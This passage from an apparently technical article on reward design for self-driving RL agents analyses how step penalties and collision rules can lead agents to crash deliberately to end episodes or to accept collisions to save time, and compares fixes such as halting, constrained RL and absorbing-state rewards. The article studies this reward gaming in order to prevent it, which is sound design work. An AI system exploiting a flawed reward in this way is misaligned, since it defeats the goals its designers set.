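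The paper also warns that value estimates could become pessimistic, but it does not measure this effect. A car whose early updates are mostly negative could learn to stand still. The paper recommends more exploration early in training so that the car has enough successes to offset the penalties.

Under the remove rule as the paper describes it, a car that collides receives no penalty and only loses its chance of reaching the goal. Without a negative step reward, crashing has no advantage over parking, because both score 0. If a designer added a negative step reward, any car with little chance of arriving would gain by crashing.

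Adding the 0.75 penalty to the remove rule would reduce the incentive to crash early but not always eliminate it. With a reward of −0.02 per step and γ = 0.99, a car that never arrives loses 1.2 points in 91 steps. It would lose only 0.75 if it crashed immediately and was removed, but 1.95 if it crashed immediately and had to stay in the scene.

Halting can waste computation, which the table doesn't show. According to the paper, the remove rule ends most early drives within 10 steps. If those cars halted after crashing instead, they would sit still for at least 81 of their 91 steps. The simulator would still have to compute those steps, but the agent would learn little about driving from them.

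### Two self-play systems from 2026

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* uses the stop rule. A car that collides, leaves the road or runs a red light halts in place but continues to receive observations, which include a collision flag. The flag helps the agent tell a halted car from one waiting in traffic, which it must do to learn a separate value for being halted. Halted cars also become obstacles for the others.

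Even if the episode continues after a crash, the step penalty may not. The paper describes its time penalty as a way to discourage stalling, but the formula applies it only to a car that is moving or accelerating, so a halted car avoids it. This hardly matters here, since the time penalty adds up to at most 0.001 points over a 20-second episode, while a collision at 1 metre per second is penalised by at least 0.1.

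Penalties for harsh acceleration and jerk are larger, up to 0.15 points per step, or 10 points over the 67 steps of an episode. A halted car presumably also stops losing these points. An untrained car that jerks constantly could therefore lose less by crashing than by driving on, particularly if it drew a low collision penalty. But it could do better by braking to a stop, which ends the jerking without a collision. The paper does not report any policy that learned to crash early.

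In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, a collision with a vehicle or the road border ends the drive if the car's random coefficient for that collision is at least 0.5. Otherwise, the drive continues.

A rough check of its results suggests that ending the drive didn't make crashing attractive. If it had, cars with border coefficients just above 0.5 should have hit the border more often than cars just below. Cars with very low coefficients left the road more often, but the frequency was about the same for all coefficients above 0.25. This is unsurprising, because cars gain reward for reaching waypoints and driving along their lane, so they have little reason to end the drive early.

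None of the three papers introduced its rule to prevent early-crash policies or tested whether it does. The paper with the 0.5 threshold gives realism as its reason, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* mentions only that halting adds stationary obstacles to the training scenes.

### When a collision saves time

A car that can drive on after a collision has no reason to crash just to end the episode, but it may still accept a collision to get somewhere sooner. Without discounting, and with a collision penalty of P = 5 and a step penalty of c = 0.1, a collision increases the total reward if it saves more than 50 steps. At ten steps per second, pushing past a car that would block the lane for six seconds (60 steps) scores higher than waiting.

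Discounting raises this threshold because later step penalties count less. At γ = 0.99, the step penalties alone justify the collision only if it saves at least 69 steps. But waiting also delays the reward for reaching the goal, which reduces the reward's discounted value and lowers the threshold. If a goal worth 30 points lies 50 steps beyond the obstacle, saving 24 steps is enough to justify the collision.

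A car can have the same incentive without a step cost if its time is limited. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, a car gets 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision. If it can only arrive in time by hitting another car, it gains 0.25 points by doing so, ignoring discounting. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, it still gains if it can reach the goal within 28 steps of the collision.

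The paper reports that cars with distant goals tried to squeeze past others and through narrow lanes before time ran out, and that they collided or left the road more often. This behaviour would fit the trade-off, but the cars may simply have failed at difficult manoeuvres. Raising the collision penalty above 1 would help to separate the two explanations, because an arrival would then never make up for a collision.

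*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* uses random collision coefficients, which show more directly how driving changes with the size of the collision penalty. A car with a coefficient of 0.05 that hits another vehicle at 1 metre per second loses 0.055 points, less than a quarter of the 0.25 it gains at each waypoint. With a coefficient of 1 and a speed of 10 metres per second, it loses 2 points, as much as it can gain from all eight waypoints of a drive.

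Smaller collision penalties led to more collisions, even though a collision didn't end the drive. Pairs in which both cars had a penalty coefficient below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. At least one such car was involved in 49% of collisions, compared with about 19% expected by chance. These figures don't show whether the cars collided deliberately to save time or just left less room.

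The stop rule prevents this kind of trade because a halted car can't use the time it saved. But the rule doesn't guarantee that a collision is worse for the agent than every other outcome. If a car gains a large reward just before the impact, for example by reaching its last waypoint at high speed, halting it afterwards reduces its total reward only slightly.

### Repeated penalties and impossible situations

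Under the ignore rule, the designer also has to decide what counts as one collision. If the code subtracts P at every step in which two cars touch, a one-second scrape at ten steps per second results in a penalty of 10P. If it subtracts P only at first contact, a car can keep pushing against another without further penalty.

Penalizing every step of contact can bring back the original problem, in which the agent ends the episode early to avoid further penalties. Suppose a car is stuck against a barrier and loses 5 points per step, while leaving the road ends the episode with a penalty of 25. If the car would otherwise stay stuck for more than five steps, it loses fewer points by leaving the road immediately.

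Ignoring collisions can also fill the training data with situations that no real car would meet, such as driving at full speed straight after a head-on impact, and a policy may learn to rely on them. Similarly, Hao's robot arm could move through pillars for a small penalty. Removing the car after a collision causes a different problem, because other agents never learn to drive around a wreck.

More time after a collision doesn't always improve learning. Wang and colleagues' robots learned faster when they could continue after one collision, but did worse than under the standard setup when they were allowed 50. A designer could compromise by letting the car continue after a first collision and halting it after the second, provided the negative step rewards continue after the halt.

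### Counting collisions separately

A designer who doesn't want to put a price on collisions can set a limit on them instead. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximizes its return while keeping a separate cost, such as the average number of collisions per drive, below a limit d. A common method subtracts λ points per collision from the reward and adjusts λ during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

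Here C is the average number of collisions in recent drives and η sets the size of the adjustment. λ rises as long as the agent collides more often than the limit allows. If a collision gains the agent 20 points by saving 200 steps, λ keeps rising until the total penalty exceeds 20 or such collisions are rare enough to stay within the limit.

The method could even deter early crashes that still end the episode. A ring-road car that crashes in every drive has C = 1, far above a limit of, say, d = 0.01, so its penalty λ would rise until it passed the break-even value of 50. The designer wouldn't have to calculate that value, but the agent would crash many times while λ rose, and might have trouble unlearning the habit. The limit also applies only to the average, so the car may still collide on purpose in one drive out of 100, and it gains most by doing so where waiting would lose the most reward.

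MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* describes a driving simulator that supports this approach. In its standard environment, hitting a vehicle or an object ends the episode and replaces that step's reward with −5. In SafeMetaDriveEnv, a version for research on safe driving, the car drives on after either kind of collision. The documented reason is that this version's scenes are extremely dangerous and ending episodes too often would make training too hard, with no mention of cars that crash to escape a penalty.

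Both versions also report a separate cost of 1 for a step with a collision or a road departure. This is useful because the reward code checks for arrival before collisions. A car that hits another vehicle as it arrives receives 10 points and no crash penalty, but the cost function still counts the collision.

The cost affects training only if the algorithm uses it. For SafeMetaDriveEnv, MetaDrive lists only collisions with vehicles and objects as exceptions to ending the episode, so leaving the road apparently still ends it. The default reward is for progress and speed, so the car has little reason to leave the road. A designer who replaced that reward with penalties would have to compare the 5-point penalty for leaving the road with the penalties the car would receive if it kept driving.

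### A reward for what follows the end

Simulating a wreck isn't the only way to make a crashed car keep losing reward. The algorithm can act as if the car had entered an absorbing state, with a reward rₐ at every later step. A step that ends the episode with reward r then has a value of

r + γrₐ/(1 − γ)

Ordinary termination corresponds to rₐ = 0, meaning that the car receives no reward on the steps after a collision. For the ring-road car with γ = 0.99, setting rₐ to −0.5 gives the collision step a value of −50.5, made up of −1 for the collision and −49.5 for the steps after it. Driving on at a loss of 0.5 per step has a value of −50, so crashing is no longer better.

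The choice of rₐ is harder when the agent has to infer its reward from demonstrations. In GAIL, the imitation-learning method mentioned earlier, a second network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward is higher for steps that look more like the expert's. Two common reward formulas are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative. If the end of an episode is worth zero, the positive formula encourages the agent to keep going and the negative one encourages it to stop, whatever the expert did.

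*Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, by Kostrikov and colleagues, addressed this by having the discriminator learn rₐ as well. If the expert's episodes end in the absorbing state, the agent is rewarded for getting there too. The algorithm also reuses stored experience and needed about a tenth as many interactions with the environment on average.

The fix has a weakness if an episode can end in success or failure. The absorbing state is the same after both, so a large reward for reaching it can make a failure look almost as good as a success. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested this in five small grid worlds. In the first two, only reaching the goal ended the episode early. In the others, the agent could also end it by failing:

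- in GoToDoor, by opening any of four doors when only the red one counted;
- in RedBlueDoors, by opening the blue door before the red one;
- in DistShift, by stepping into lava.

They trained each method three times and tested each trained agent in 20 episodes. The table gives the success rates:

| Reward | Empty room | Key and door | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
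| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Learned absorbing reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Positive or negative | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |
| Constant −0.69 per step | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |

The 26% in GoToDoor is close to the 25% expected from an agent that opens a door at random, which fits the objection. But Jena and colleagues tested their own version of the algorithm, which couldn't reuse old experience, so the comparison may be unfair to the original. A designer could also try separate absorbing states for crashes and arrivals, in which case a driving agent's demonstrations would contain only the state that follows an arrival.

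The constant reward in the last row comes from a discriminator that learned nothing and gave every step a probability of 50%. It contains no information about the task and works like a step cost of 0.69 with no crash penalty. In the empty room, the step cost alone was enough to get the agent to the goal, because reaching it was the only way to end the episode early. In GoToDoor, Jena and colleagues saw the agent head for the nearest door, whatever its colour. This is among the most direct evidence that a step cost makes agents end the episode in the quickest way available, although these agents moved around a grid rather than driving.

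An imitation method can also seem to work for the wrong reason. The perfect score in the empty room required no demonstrations, and Freire and colleagues warn that a bias towards ending episodes inflates results in any task where ending early is the aim.

Jena and colleagues propose the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for steps that look like the expert's and negative for the rest. An agent gains nothing by wandering in circles, because the negative rewards cancel the positive ones, and it misses later positive rewards if it ends the episode early.

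Their argument relies on a discriminator that always recognizes the expert's actions and an agent that can follow the expert almost to the end. An agent early in training, whose every step looks wrong, receives only negative rewards and would gain by ending the episode at once. The reward used by Toromanoff and colleagues has the same weakness, since it is positive for a good driver and negative for a bad one. The agents in these grid worlds evidently got past that stage, but a long drive gives an agent many more chances to fail before it does.

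### Relabelling a collision as a truncation

The ring-road developer tried something that looks similar to an absorbing state. According to *Reward Redesign*, the program reported each collision as a truncation, so the learning algorithm added an estimate of future value instead of zero. The developer abandoned this because it complicated the code without addressing the underlying incentive.

Bootstrapping after an episode is truncated is sound when the truncation is arbitrary. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of time limit. If the limit is part of the task, the agent should be able to observe how much time is left. If the limit only makes training more convenient, the algorithm should bootstrap from the value of the last state. They add that bootstrapping this way also applies to episodes cut short for other reasons.

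*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* uses it at the end of episodes that last 20, 30 or 40 seconds. A car driving normally when time runs out is in a situation that other cars pass through mid-drive. The data from those cars include what happens next, so the algorithm can correct its estimate.

No such correction is possible for a collision that always ends the drive. The simulator never produces a step that starts in the crash state, so the algorithm never calculates a target for its value. The estimate depends on how the network started out and on what it has learned about similar states. For the ring-road car with γ = 0.99, the result could be almost anything:

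| Estimated value of the crash state | Target for the collision step | Compared with driving on (−50) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 49 points better |
| −25 | −25.8 | 24 points better |
| −50 | −50.5 | 0.5 points worse |
| −100 | −100 | 50 points worse |

If the network represents contact with another car very differently from other states, its estimate of the crash state's value may stay near where it started, often close to zero. The relabelled collision is then as attractive as before. If the network gives the crash state the same value as the state just before it, each collision moves that value towards −1 plus 0.99 times itself. The value settles at −100, as if the car crashed again at every step. That would deter crashing, but only because of how the network happens to generalize.

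Relabelling can therefore remove the incentive, contrary to the developer's verdict, but it isn't guaranteed to. Halting the car supplies the missing data. Once the wreck has brought traffic to a standstill, each further step loses at least 6.75 points and leads to another step as a wreck, so the agent's estimate for that state moves towards −675 or lower, far below the −50 for driving on. Instead of running to the end of the episode, the simulator could halt the car, keep subtracting the step penalty until traffic has stood still for a few steps, and then truncate the episode, as long as the observations show that the car has crashed. The algorithm would then bootstrap from a state whose value it has learned from actual rewards, and the simulator would spend far less time on wrecks.
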